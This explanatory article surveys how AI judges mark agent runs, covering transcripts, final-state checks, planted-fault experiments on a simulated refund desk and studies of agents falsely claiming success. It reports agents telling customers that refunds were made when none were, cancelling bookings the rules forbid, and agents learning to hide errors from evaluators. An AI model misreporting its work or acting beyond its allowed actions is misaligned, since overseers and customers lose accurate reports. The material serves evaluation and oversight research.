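# What AI judges of agent runs are shown: transcripts, final state and reference solutions

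## How an AI judge marks an agent's run, and what it can be shown

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. It looks up records, fills in forms, edits files or clicks through web pages until it reports that the task is finished. People who build or buy agents need to know how often that report is true. Checking by hand is slow, so they often give the job to a second language model, called the judge. The judge reads evidence of what the agent did and returns a verdict, usually pass or fail, sometimes with a confidence level. Developers use these verdicts to score agents on benchmarks, monitor them at work and train new ones.

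*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service. The agent tells a customer that the reservation is up to date and that a $686 refund has gone to the card, but the airline's database has no record of a refund.

Whether a judge catches this depends first on what it gets to read. Whoever sets up the judge could give it any of the following:

- The agent's closing message. This contains the claim and nothing to test it against. An agent that really had paid out the $686 could have written the same sentence.
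- The full transcript, with the customer's messages, every tool call and whatever came back. If the agent never called a refund tool, there is no such call in the transcript, and a judge that compares the claim with the calls can find the gap. But a transcript records what the tools returned, which isn't always what happened. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, describes servers that drop a response after the database has already saved the record, so the agent gets no confirmation of a write that in fact went through.
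- A final screenshot, if the agent worked through a web page or a desktop program. It shows whatever was open at the end, perhaps the reservation page, perhaps a confirmation banner. The refund record may sit on a page that nobody opened. For desktop tasks, *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) lists hidden files, configuration and application state among the things a screenshot leaves out.
- The database contents. A search for refunds on that reservation comes back empty, so the claim is false. The search does not settle whether the airline owed the customer anything.
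- A hidden specification of the task, from the people who designed the test: what the customer wants, which actions a correct agent would take, how the run should end. If the airline's rules forbid the refund, an empty refund table is the right ending and the agent's fault lies in what it told the customer. On its own, though, the specification contains no information about this particular run.

A database check easily answers the refund question, but people still use judges because someone has to write such checks for each task. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) point out in *AGENTREWARDBENCH* that a fixed rule can also miss a valid success its author did not foresee, such as a different but equally suitable listing on a classifieds site. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add in *OSReward* that stored runs have no live environment left to inspect, and that many real tasks have no checkable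 outcome.

### The terms

A *trajectory*, or run, is the full record of one attempt at a task. For web agents Lù and colleagues write it as a sequence:

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

Each o is an observation of the browser, each r is the agent's reasoning at that point, and each a is the action it took next. A single observation is bulky. It includes a screenshot, the page's tree of elements, and a text outline derived from that tree, and few judges get all of this for every step.

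A judge's *view* is the part of the run it is shown, plus any material from outside the run. A view can be a bare list of actions, a summary by another language model, or the last five screenshots with the text of every step. Length limits can also shorten it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which concerns judges of software fixes, cuts off most texts at 20,000 characters before showing them to the model that acts as adjudicator. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, defines a *judge* as a map from a view to a verdict.

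The *transcript* is the text part of the run: messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Usage varies, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript" and "trajectory" as the same thing. Within the transcript, it helps to distinguish the *agent's account*, which is what the agent writes about its work in its reasoning and closing message, from the tool outputs, which the agent did not write.

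The *final state* is the condition of the environment when the run ends, including its database rows, files and settings. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A *state check* is a program that tests the final state against the task's conditions. τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service conversations, has one for each task. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a run passes if its final state is equivalent to a target state, which the designers obtain from a list of correct tool calls.

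Much of the ground truth that researchers use to measure judges comes from state checks, so weaknesses in those checks matter. A single test of the end state ignores how the agent got there. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, therefore lets designers add other criteria, such as whether the agent gave the customer certain information or took particular actions. Some properties are also hard to check with a program. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark built around programmatic checks, left out 17 generated tasks that had at least one criterion, such as layout or visual alignment, that its programs could not fully verify. Designers also make mistakes. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

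A *privileged reference* is anything the judge receives that the agent did not, such as the hidden specification in the refund case. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the adjudicator receives the fix that a project's maintainers merged, along with their changes to the tests. The ordinary judges in that study see neither. The adjudicator is also told that a candidate may be correct even if it differs from the reference.

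A *false success* is a failed run in which the agent claims to have completed the task. Advani examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs and found false successes in 616 of them. *False credit* is a judge's verdict of success on a failed run. The refund run is a false success however it is judged, and a judge that passes it gives false credit.

### Same view, same verdict

Apart from what it learned in training and the instructions it works under, a judge has only its view to go on. Write V(A) for the view of run A. Then, for any given judge:

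if V(A) = V(B), then P(pass | A) = P(pass | B)

This holds even if A succeeded and B failed. If the judge model always picks the most likely next word, the two verdicts are identical. If it samples at random, they can differ, but only by chance. Mohammadi confirmed this on 151 pairs, each made of a correct run and a copy with a planted fault that left the agent's reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply gave the same verdict, confidence and written rationale for both runs in every pair.

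A more capable judge would do no better on such a pair. Suppose a judge passes each of the two runs, one success and one failure, with probability p. It is right about the success with probability p and right about the failure with probability 1 − p, so on average it gets one of the two right, whatever p is. A stricter prompt lowers p, which makes the judge less likely to pass the failure but more likely, by the same amount, to reject the success.

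If a judge sees the same thing in 100 runs, of which 70 succeeded, passing them all wrongly credits 30 failures, while failing them all wrongly rejects 70 successes. Passing 80% of them wrongly credits 24 failures on average (0.8 × 30). Abrich states the same result for a single screenshot when the deciding fact is off screen, such as in a closed mail folder or an unvisited tab of a patient's record. Among runs with the same visible screen, the share that a judge wrongly passes equals its pass rate multiplied by the failure rate. Opening the relevant page or querying the saved record solves this by revealing the missing fact.

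The phrase "among runs with the same visible screen" matters because a partial view can still be useful. Confirmation banners presumably appear more often after real refunds than after imaginary ones, so a judge could use them to do much better than guessing across a mixed batch. But it cannot tell a real refund with a banner from an imaginary refund with the same banner.

When what the evaluator sees has more than one plausible explanation, the verdict depends on what the evaluator assumes. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a human evaluator who sees only observations and forms a belief about what lies behind them. In their example, an agent installs graphics drivers and sends the error messages to a system address that discards them. The evaluator sees a log without errors, which could mean that the installation failed and the errors were hidden, or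 that the agent never touched the system. An evaluator who interprets clean logs optimistically will prefer hidden errors to visible ones, and an agent trained on those preferences learns to hide errors.

The limit applies to judges that see only what someone else chose in advance, and not, as Mohammadi notes, to a judge that can query the database with its own tools before it answers.

### Missing evidence and underweighted evidence

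So a judge may give false credit either because it was not shown the deciding fact or because it gave that fact too little weight.

The refund run can illustrate either cause. If the judge reads only the closing message, it cannot learn that the refund does not exist, so the evidence is missing. If the judge reads the whole transcript, in which the agent never calls a refund tool, and still passes the run because the closing message sounds so sure, the evidence was present but underweighted. To tell the causes apart, one can ask whether a successful run would have looked different to the judge in some way that bears on the task. In the second case it would have, because a real refund would have left a tool call in the transcript, although a missing call is easy to overlook.

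Showing a judge more evidence fixes only the errors caused by missing evidence. Adding the database contents helps a judge that saw only the agent's closing message, but it may do little for one that already had the answer and accepted the agent's account instead.

Advani offers some evidence that the underweighted kind is common. Five judge models read transcripts of true and false successes and were scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect (the next part explains it). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576 with the full transcript. Adding the hidden task specification raised this to 0.632. Deleting the agent's closing message instead, without adding the specification, raised it to 0.640. Each score rests on only about 200 runs, so differences of this size could be noise, but neither change took the judge far from guessing. Advani concludes that judges "do not lack information, they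 fail to use it". That seems right for most of the shortfall, though perhaps not all of it, since a judge without the specification may not know what the airline's policy required.

Sun and colleagues report a similar pattern for agents that operate computers through the screen. Their judges could see screenshots but still relied far more on the agent's written narrative. Better screenshots are therefore unlikely to fix the problem. Changing the judge's instructions or model, or hiding the agent's account, would at least address the judge's reliance on that narrative.

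### Scoring the judge

Researchers score judges with a handful of measures, and one invented example covers them. Take 100 runs, of which 60 succeeded and 40 failed. A judge returns these verdicts:

| | Run succeeded | Run failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Judge fails it | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge is right 78 times out of 100. *Precision* is the share of passed runs that really succeeded, here 54 of 70, or 77%. *Recall* is the share of real successes that the judge passed, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of failed runs that the judge passed, here 16 of 40, or 40%. This rate measures false credit directly, and it makes the judge look much worse than the 78% does.

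*AUROC* (also AUC) is calculated from a score for each run, such as the judge's confidence that the run succeeded. It is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher score, with ties counting half. With 60 successes and 40 failures, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs, so a count of 1,920 gives an AUROC of 0.80. If AUROC is below 0.5, the judge tends to score failures above successes. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a judge with a good AUROC can still pass far too many runs if the confidence required for a pass is set too low.

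*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for luck. The judge agrees with the truth on 78% of runs. A judge that passed 70% of runs at random would agree on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain:

κ = (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.52

A judge that passes every run would be right on 60% of these runs but have a kappa of zero. Researchers also use kappa to compare two judges with each other, but a high value there is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both judges can make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.71 between pairs of their top judges, which also tended to misjudge the same hard runs.

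All of this took "success" as the positive class, the thing the judge is trying to detect. Lù and colleagues count this way. Mohammadi counts "fault found" as the positive class, and Advani computes AUROC with false success as the target. The choice changes several of the numbers, although the judge and the runs stay the same:

| Measure | Positive class: success | Positive class: fault found |
|---|---|---|
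| Precision | 54 of 70 = 77% | 24 of 30 = 80% |
| Recall | 54 of 60 = 90% | 24 of 40 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 16 of 40 = 40% | 6 of 60 = 10% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The same judge could have a reported "false positive rate" of 10% in one paper and 40% in another, depending on whether "positive" means that the run failed or succeeded. Sun and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting success recall (90% for this judge), fail recall (60%) and the average of the two, balanced accuracy (75%).

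Another problem with precision is that it changes with the share of runs that fail. Suppose only 5 runs in 100 fail and the judge behaves as before. It flags 3 of the 5 failures and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 successes, so its precision drops from 80% to 24%. Mohammadi therefore leads with recall on faults and the share of clean runs the judge leaves unflagged, neither of which depends on how common faults are. Precision figures from benchmarks with different failure rates are not directly comparable.

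## Judging from the final reply or from every step: planted faults in a support desk

To tell whether a judge missed a fault because it wasn't shown the evidence or because it gave the evidence too little weight, a researcher has to know what went wrong in each run and whether the judge was shown any sign of it. With real agents, people usually have to label the runs, and they make mistakes too. Mohammadi avoided this problem by building a simulated support desk, scripting an agent that always handles its cases correctly, and planting one known fault at a time in its runs.

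### The desk and its six faults

The desk handles refund requests for an online shop. The agent has seven tools. Three fetch a customer, an order or a refund policy, and the other four check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and send the reply. A written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm eligibility. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate if the customer is not eligible, and state only what the tool outputs support in its reply. Some customers are due a full refund and some a refund minus a restocking fee. The rest need escalation, for instance because the return window has closed or the order belongs to someone else.

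The refund tool does not enforce any of this. Like a real payments system, it pays out even if nobody has checked the order's eligibility, so an agent can break the procedure and still issue the correct refund.

A program plants each fault by making one edit to the scripted agent's list of tool calls and replaying the list on a fresh copy of the desk, so the tool outputs are what the desk really returns. The 400 runs include 100 clean runs and 50 with each kind of fault. A faulty run's *clean parent* is the correct run it was made from.

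| Fault | The single edit | Refund or escalation still correct? | Reply changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a made-up product code | Yes | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without checking eligibility | Only if a full refund was due | No |
| Ignored result | Refunds the order total although the check authorised less | No | No |
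| Early stop | Stops before refunding or escalating and sends a holding message | No | Yes |
| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply | Yes | Yes |

The first four kinds of fault, 200 in total, leave the reply identical to the clean parent's. In 175 of the 300 faulty runs, the case still ends with the right refund or escalation, so a state check would pass them. This happens outside the simulation too. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that 27–78% of the successes τ-bench credited to three agents involved violations of procedure or interaction rules.

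### Recall without detection

The two main judges both used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and received the written procedure and the list of fault types. One read only the customer's request and the final reply. The other also read every thought, tool call and tool output, and was instructed to check each step against the procedure. The reply-only prompt included a warning that unseen steps are not evidence of a failure, which should have discouraged that judge from flagging runs just because it could not verify them.

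The reply-only judge detected none of the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged. It saw the same text for each faulty run as for its clean parent, so it gave both the same verdict. Yet its recall on these faults (the share of faulty runs it flagged) was 34% to 76%, which on its own would probably make it look like a mediocre but useful detector.

Mohammadi measures this with *paired discrimination*:

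Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

For the wrong-tool faults, the reply-only judge flagged 17 of the 50 faulty runs and 17 of the 50 clean parents:

Δ = 17/50 − 17/50 = 0

For early stops, where the customer gets a holding message instead of an answer, it flagged all 50 faulty runs and again 17 of the parents:

Δ = 50/50 − 17/50 = +0.66

A judge scores +1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean one, and 0 if it flags everything or nothing. The main results below give recall over all 50 faults of each kind, and Δ over the 251 faults (of 300) whose clean parent was among the 100 clean runs.

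| Fault | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step judge: recall | Step judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Invented argument | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Ignored result | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
| *Clean runs flagged* | *33%* | | *0%* | |

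Recall varied from 34% to 76% across fault types because the judge flagged some kinds of case more often than others, not because it detected the faults. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund and 10 of the 16 in which the customer had already had one, but none of the other 50. Recall was high for skipped checks and ignored results because they occur only where a refund is due. It was low for wrong-tool faults, which occur in every kind of case.

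A rerun two months later used the same model weights and prompt but a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on these four kinds of fault fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was zero both times.

Sorting the faults by seriousness does not make recall a reliable measure either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the outcome and 45% of those that did not. The higher rate is weak evidence that it detects serious errors, because more than half of its flags on the serious faults (55 of 105) fell on runs with unchanged replies. Subtracting the parents' flag rates reduces the 84% to +0.39, all of it from early stops, and the 45% to +0.05.

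### What reading every step added

The step judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. The reply-only judge had trouble with these faults because it lacked evidence of them, and providing that evidence with an instruction to use it was enough to fix the problem.

This result rests on only 100 clean runs, so the 95% confidence interval allows a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct. Also, in 75 of the 200 faulty runs, the unedited reply states the authorised amount although the desk paid out more. This mismatch gave the step judge a second clue, which a real agent might not leave. When Mohammadi let a model run the desk, its replies stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 cases. Still, the judge also caught the other 125 faults, which had no such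 mismatch.

The judge did much worse on invented promises, catching only 9 of 50. The program drew these from four stock sentences, and the judge flagged the one about a €10 apology voucher all 8 times it appeared. In the 42 runs that used one of the other three (a replacement on its way, a cancelled subscription, a courier booked for the morning), it missed the promise 41 times.

The judge seems to have given too little weight to evidence it had. It was shown every tool output, a procedure that forbids unsupported statements, and a list of faults that included unsupported claims. In one run, the reply mentions cancelling a subscription that appears nowhere in the tool outputs. The judge checked all six steps, found no fault, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. By a keyword count, the judge mentions the reply in 39 of its 41 rationales for cases where it missed an invented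 promise, and in 11 it cites the invented sentence and accepts it. The result fits Advani's finding that judges reading real agents' transcripts miss false claims of completion.

A majority vote over three samples from the same judge tripled the cost and caught 8 promises instead of 9. For 32 of the 42 promises that the vote missed, none of the three samples raised a flag, so no vote among them could have caught those promises. A separate check that compares each sentence of the reply with the tool outputs seems the obvious remedy, but Mohammadi did not test one.

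Ordinary code could not replace an AI judge. A checker with eight fixed rules caught every fault of four kinds at no cost, but it missed all the wrong-tool faults and all the invented promises because no rule checked the order of the tool calls or the content of the reply. Mohammadi later added a ninth rule that required the scripted order of calls. It caught all 50 wrong-tool faults, but when a model ran the desk, it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original eight rules had passed.

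### The view or the instruction?

The two judges were shown different material and given different prompts, so the comparison so far does not show which difference mattered. Mohammadi therefore published predictions for all four combinations of material and prompt, then ran them in a single session. This time the set included the clean run that each fault was planted in, which brought the number of clean runs to 141.

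| View | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, invented promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0 | +0.14 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.18 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.26 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.18 |

No instruction helped when the model couldn't see the steps. (The −0.01 comes from one pair in 200 where the model gave different verdicts on identical input, because of a quirk in the software serving it.) The instruction added another 0.31 when the model could see the steps.

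That 0.31 comes entirely from two kinds of fault. Even when told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to, the judge flagged all 100 runs in which the agent had skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount. It flagged only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong-tool faults. In those two groups the customer got the right outcome and a true reply, so a judge that passes them is arguably following its prompt. It would be a stretch to conclude that the judge noticed every fault it passed and chose to discount it. The safer conclusion is that a judge with a full transcript may still pass procedural faults unless it is told to report them.

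None of the four combinations did well on invented promises. The differences between them are small enough to be due to chance, and the result is based on only four sentences.

### Smaller and larger judges

Mohammadi also gave the step-checking prompt to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its recall was 99% but its paired discrimination was about zero. Its F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, was still 0.85, against 0.71 for the reply-only judge, because three quarters of the runs were faulty. In 222 of its 297 correct flags, the model named the exact step where the fault lay. It therefore picked up something about where the faults were, but did not use this in its verdicts. The test used one model and one prompt, so it can't show which of them caused the problem.

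Both models are small and date from 2024, and a current frontier model might catch the invented promises. It still could not detect faults that leave the reply unchanged if it read only the reply, but it could admit that it cannot tell. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested whether five frontier models would admit this when a record was insufficient. It used pairs of faulty runs whose visible records were identical although the fault began in a different place in each, and told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" when the record did not settle the origin. On the more detailed records, Claude Opus 5 named a single origin anyway in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. On sparse records, none of the five models named a single origin. A prompt that told the models to eliminate rival explanations first lowered the rate to zero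 for Claude Opus 5 and to 39% for GPT-5.5, but the two models at 100% did not improve. Locating a fault is a different task from passing or failing a run, but these results suggest that a strong model can answer confidently from a long and detailed record even when the deciding fact is absent.

### Planted faults and an agent's own

These results may not carry over to real agents, because they all come from one simulated desk with equal numbers of six faults that Mohammadi chose. To see which faults occur naturally, Mohammadi let the 14B model handle 60 cases itself. The rule checker and a check of the outcome flagged 13 of these runs, all because the model stopped early, which is a fault that does change the reply. Neither check can detect a wrong tool or an invented promise, so the runs may have had other faults.

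The step judge did worse here, flagging 6 of the 13 early stops, compared with 44 of 50 planted ones in the same round of tests. In all 7 that it passed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that read like a resolution. The planted early stops had all ended with an obvious holding message. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checks had passed, while the step judge flagged only 4 of those. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to rank the two judges, and the same model was both agent and judge. Even so, the results show that the step judge can miss many of a real agent's faults despite its perfect score on the planted procedural ones.

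Paired discrimination is also harder to compute on ordinary logs, because a real failure has no matching run without the fault. A team that wants to measure it for its own judge has to plant faults in runs it knows are correct.

### An answer without the search behind it

When an agent's job is to find information, a judge that sees only the final answer cannot see how the agent searched. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent that had to say whether a particular page had been created in a simulated company's internal Confluence wiki. The agent answered that it had not, citing a meeting and another wiki page. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it. Two frontier models that read only the question and the answer scored the response 0.90 and 0.85. One of them praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date", although the model had no way of knowing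 what the agent had checked.

GroundEval uses no judge model. A program compares the agent's recorded searches with a list of places it should have looked, and compares its answer with a known truth. It gave this run 0 for the answer and 0.27 for the search. Anyone with the answer key would have marked the answer wrong, so Flynt goes too far in presenting the case as one that scoring final answers cannot catch. The case does show that two strong models can give high marks to an unsupported "no" when they have neither the key nor the log. But it is a single example, and Flynt did not test whether the same judges would have noticed the gap in the search if they had seen the log.

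### A transcript without a run behind it

Showing the judge every step helps only if the steps took place. An, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *AgentVidBench*, which tests agents on difficult questions about videos. Their judge scores each transcript from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a list of the evidence that a sound investigation would have to find. The judge is not shown the right answer.

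The judge gave simple bluffs low scores. For 50 questions, the researchers wrote transcripts that confidently asserted the correct answer and gave plausible reasoning but contained no observations. These averaged 0.10, against 0.76 for genuine runs on the same questions. When the researchers deleted everything in a genuine transcript that supported one required piece of evidence, the score fell by 0.41.

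But An and colleagues concede that the judge cannot reliably tell a real transcript from one written afterwards by someone who knows the answer and includes every required piece of evidence. They did not measure this, but it follows from the fact that such a forgery can match a real transcript word for word. They guard against it in their own benchmark by withholding the answers from the agents and recording each observation as a tool call returns it. Likewise, the tool outputs in Mohammadi's support desk come from the desk, not the agent. This protection is missing when a judge reads an agent's own write-up of its steps.

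## Transcripts checked against databases: refunds claimed but never made

Mohammadi knew what was wrong with each run because a program had planted the fault. When an agent fails on its own, the fault isn't known in advance, but on some benchmarks checking a database can establish most of what happened. Advani used two such benchmarks to measure how often agents claim work they have not done, and whether a judge reading the transcript notices.

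### Where the truth comes from

The first benchmark was τ²-bench, with its simulated customer-service conversations. The original τ-bench paper defines the reward for a run as a product:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. The run fails if either is 0. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes the same two checks for τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. For the newer telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues instead wrote functions that test the final state directly, for example whether the customer's phone has service.

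The second benchmark, AppWorld, has 750 tasks in nine simulated personal apps, including email, shopping and payments. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), its tests check the state for unintended changes as well as task completion. An agent that pays the right friend but also empties a shopping cart would presumably fail. AppWorld agents can write a status of "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Comparing that status with the test result identifies false claims of success without anyone interpreting the agent's prose.

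### Sorting the failures

Advani collected 9,876 τ²-bench runs from the public leaderboard, of which 1,730 had failed. The agents were built on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. To find out how the agents had reported their failures, Advani used text patterns to search each closing message for claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set", and for admissions of failure or handovers, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human.

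A failed run is a *false success* if only the first set matches, an *honest failure* if only the second does, and *ambiguous* if both or neither match. The last three columns below give shares of the failed runs.

| Domain | Runs | Failed | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
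| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% (616) | 44% (753) | 21% (361) |

So about one run in 16 ended with a false claim of success. Among failed runs, the share with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, but Advani found that its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

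The patterns are crude, but a human reader agreed with them on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs. The sample left out the ambiguous runs, so the true number of false successes could be much higher than 616.

The 3% for telecom is hard to interpret. In telecom the simulated customer also has tools and can look at the phone, so it can easily contradict a false "it's fixed". Advani suggests that this kind of independent check may reduce false successes, but calls this a hypothesis because it rests on 15 runs in one domain. The patterns may also undercount false successes here, since they suit refunds and bookings, and a message such as "your data is working now" matches none of them. But undercounting can't explain most of the gap, because the share would be only 21% even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success.

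For AppWorld, Advani started with 8,190 published runs by older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, in four agent designs. Advani dropped two of the designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished, and also dropped runs that stopped without writing a status. That left 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of them (76%) the agent had reported success.

This 76% depends heavily on the exclusions. In the two designs that Advani kept, another 1,042 runs stopped without any status. If those runs all failed, as seems likely, false successes make up 49% of the failures, which is close to the airline and retail figures. For someone who has to rely on these agents, a more useful figure is the share of reported successes that were false, which was 71% (1,425 of 2,014).

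### Done, but not allowed

In some of the 616 false successes on τ²-bench, the agent probably did what it claimed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline run in which a customer wants to cancel a booking that the company's rules don't allow to be cancelled. The agent cancels it anyway. The run fails the state check because the database should have been left unchanged. But if the agent then writes "your reservation has been cancelled", that statement is true. Advani's patterns would still count the run as a false success, because they test only the wording of the closing message in a run already known to have failed.

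Im's figures suggest that such runs are common in the airline domain. In 58 of 300 airline runs by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the agent changed the database on a task where it should have changed nothing. This happened in 2 of 240 retail runs. Advani's agents use different and mostly newer models, so these rates may not apply to them.

A judge can detect a refund that never happened from the tool calls alone, but to detect a forbidden cancellation it must also know the airline's rules, which Advani's plain prompt does not add to the transcript.

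The state check can also be wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 112 τ²-bench retail runs by the model Kimi-K2.6. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 11 runs, and 8 of these were good runs that the benchmark had failed. In one error the paper describes, a customer asked what the remaining flights would cost after some cancellations. The agent correctly answered $708 and left the database in the correct state. The run failed because the program searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

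If an agent truthfully reports at the end of a run like this that it made the cancellations, Advani's method counts the run as a false success, and a judge that correctly passes it is marked wrong. If benchmark errors were as frequent in Advani's retail runs as in this audit, they would account for about a third of the 895 retail failures, though this estimate is very rough because the audit covers one agent and a small sample. Such errors lower the score of even a perfect judge, and they may explain some of the judges' poor results below.

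### Five judges, six prompts

Advani tested the judges on a balanced set of about 95 false successes, 105 true successes and 105 honest failures. Each judge answered whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Advani combined the two into a failure score, so "completed" with confidence 0.9 scores 0.1, and "not completed" with confidence 0.9 scores 0.9.

Each judge worked under five conditions. One showed only the full transcript. Another removed the closing message, and a third removed everything the agent had written. The other two kept the full transcript but told the judge either to use a checklist (with questions such as whether the tool results indicated success and whether the actions matched the request) or to go through the run turn by turn. Three of the judges also received the full transcript together with the hidden task specification, which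 contains the customer's scenario, the expected actions and the evaluation criteria.

These are the AUROCs for telling false successes from true ones, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Plain + specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
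| No agent text | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |

The best result in the table is 0.640, for Sonnet without the closing message. Asking the judges to be more careful did not help much. The checklist did not change Sonnet's score, and no judge scored above 0.65 when Advani tried a sceptical wording that warned of agents claiming work they had not done.

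### Did the specification help?

Adding the specification to the front of the plain prompt raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, and left Llama's nearly unchanged (0.530 to 0.528). Advani argues that it did not help, because Sonnet went from 0.640 to 0.632 with the specification. This is the wrong comparison, because the 0.640 comes from the condition without the closing message, and the prompt with the specification includes that message.

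These gains could also be noise, since each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04. Differences measured on the same runs are less noisy than that, but Advani gives no interval for them. The specification may have helped two of the three judges a little.

The study did not test judges with the specification but without the closing message, which is the obvious combination to try. If the two gains added up, Sonnet would reach about 0.70, above the ceiling the paper reports.

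Advani's broader point holds in a weaker form. Even when Sonnet had the specification, which listed what a correct agent would do, and a transcript of what the agent did, it ranked only 63% of the pairs correctly.

### Honest failures looked worse

Advani also compared the failure scores of false successes with those of honest failures. Across all 25 combinations of judge and condition, excluding the specification runs, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30. This means that in 70% to 82% of pairs, the judge gave a higher failure score to the run where the agent admitted failure than to the one where it claimed success.

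The low AUROCs show that failed runs got milder verdicts when the agent claimed success. Anyone who trains or selects agents on such verdicts would be rewarding them for not admitting failure. Advani's description of the judges as anti-correlated with the truth here is too strong, though. The judges were asked only whether the task was complete, and every run in both groups had failed. A perfect judge would reject them all with full confidence, and its AUROC would be 0.5 because all the scores would tie.

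Advani's explanation is that judges rely on confident wording. In a small experiment that tested this directly, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to claim success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. For example, a message that began by admitting that the refund needed manual approval became an announcement that the refund had gone through. GPT-4o and Sonnet, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs that had contained an explicit admission of failure. Only the wording differed, so it must have caused those changes.

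But the other 34 verdicts did not change. And honest failures looked worse even when the judge saw nothing the agent had written, since the 25 combinations include those cases, so something else in the transcript must have contributed. Perhaps agents that give up make fewer changes to the database, or the customer's replies reveal how the conversation went.

The AppWorld judge test has a more basic problem. Three judges had to tell 100 false successes from 100 honest failures. The set had no true successes, so the right answer to "did the agent complete its task?" was "no" all 200 times. Advani presents the best AUROC, 0.537, as a failure, but a perfect judge would have scored 0.5. Scores well below 0.5 are more informative, and Sonnet's were between 0.27 and 0.37, so it too was more lenient towards agents that had reported success. None of these scores measures how often a judge would pass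 a false success.

### Why counting words worked better

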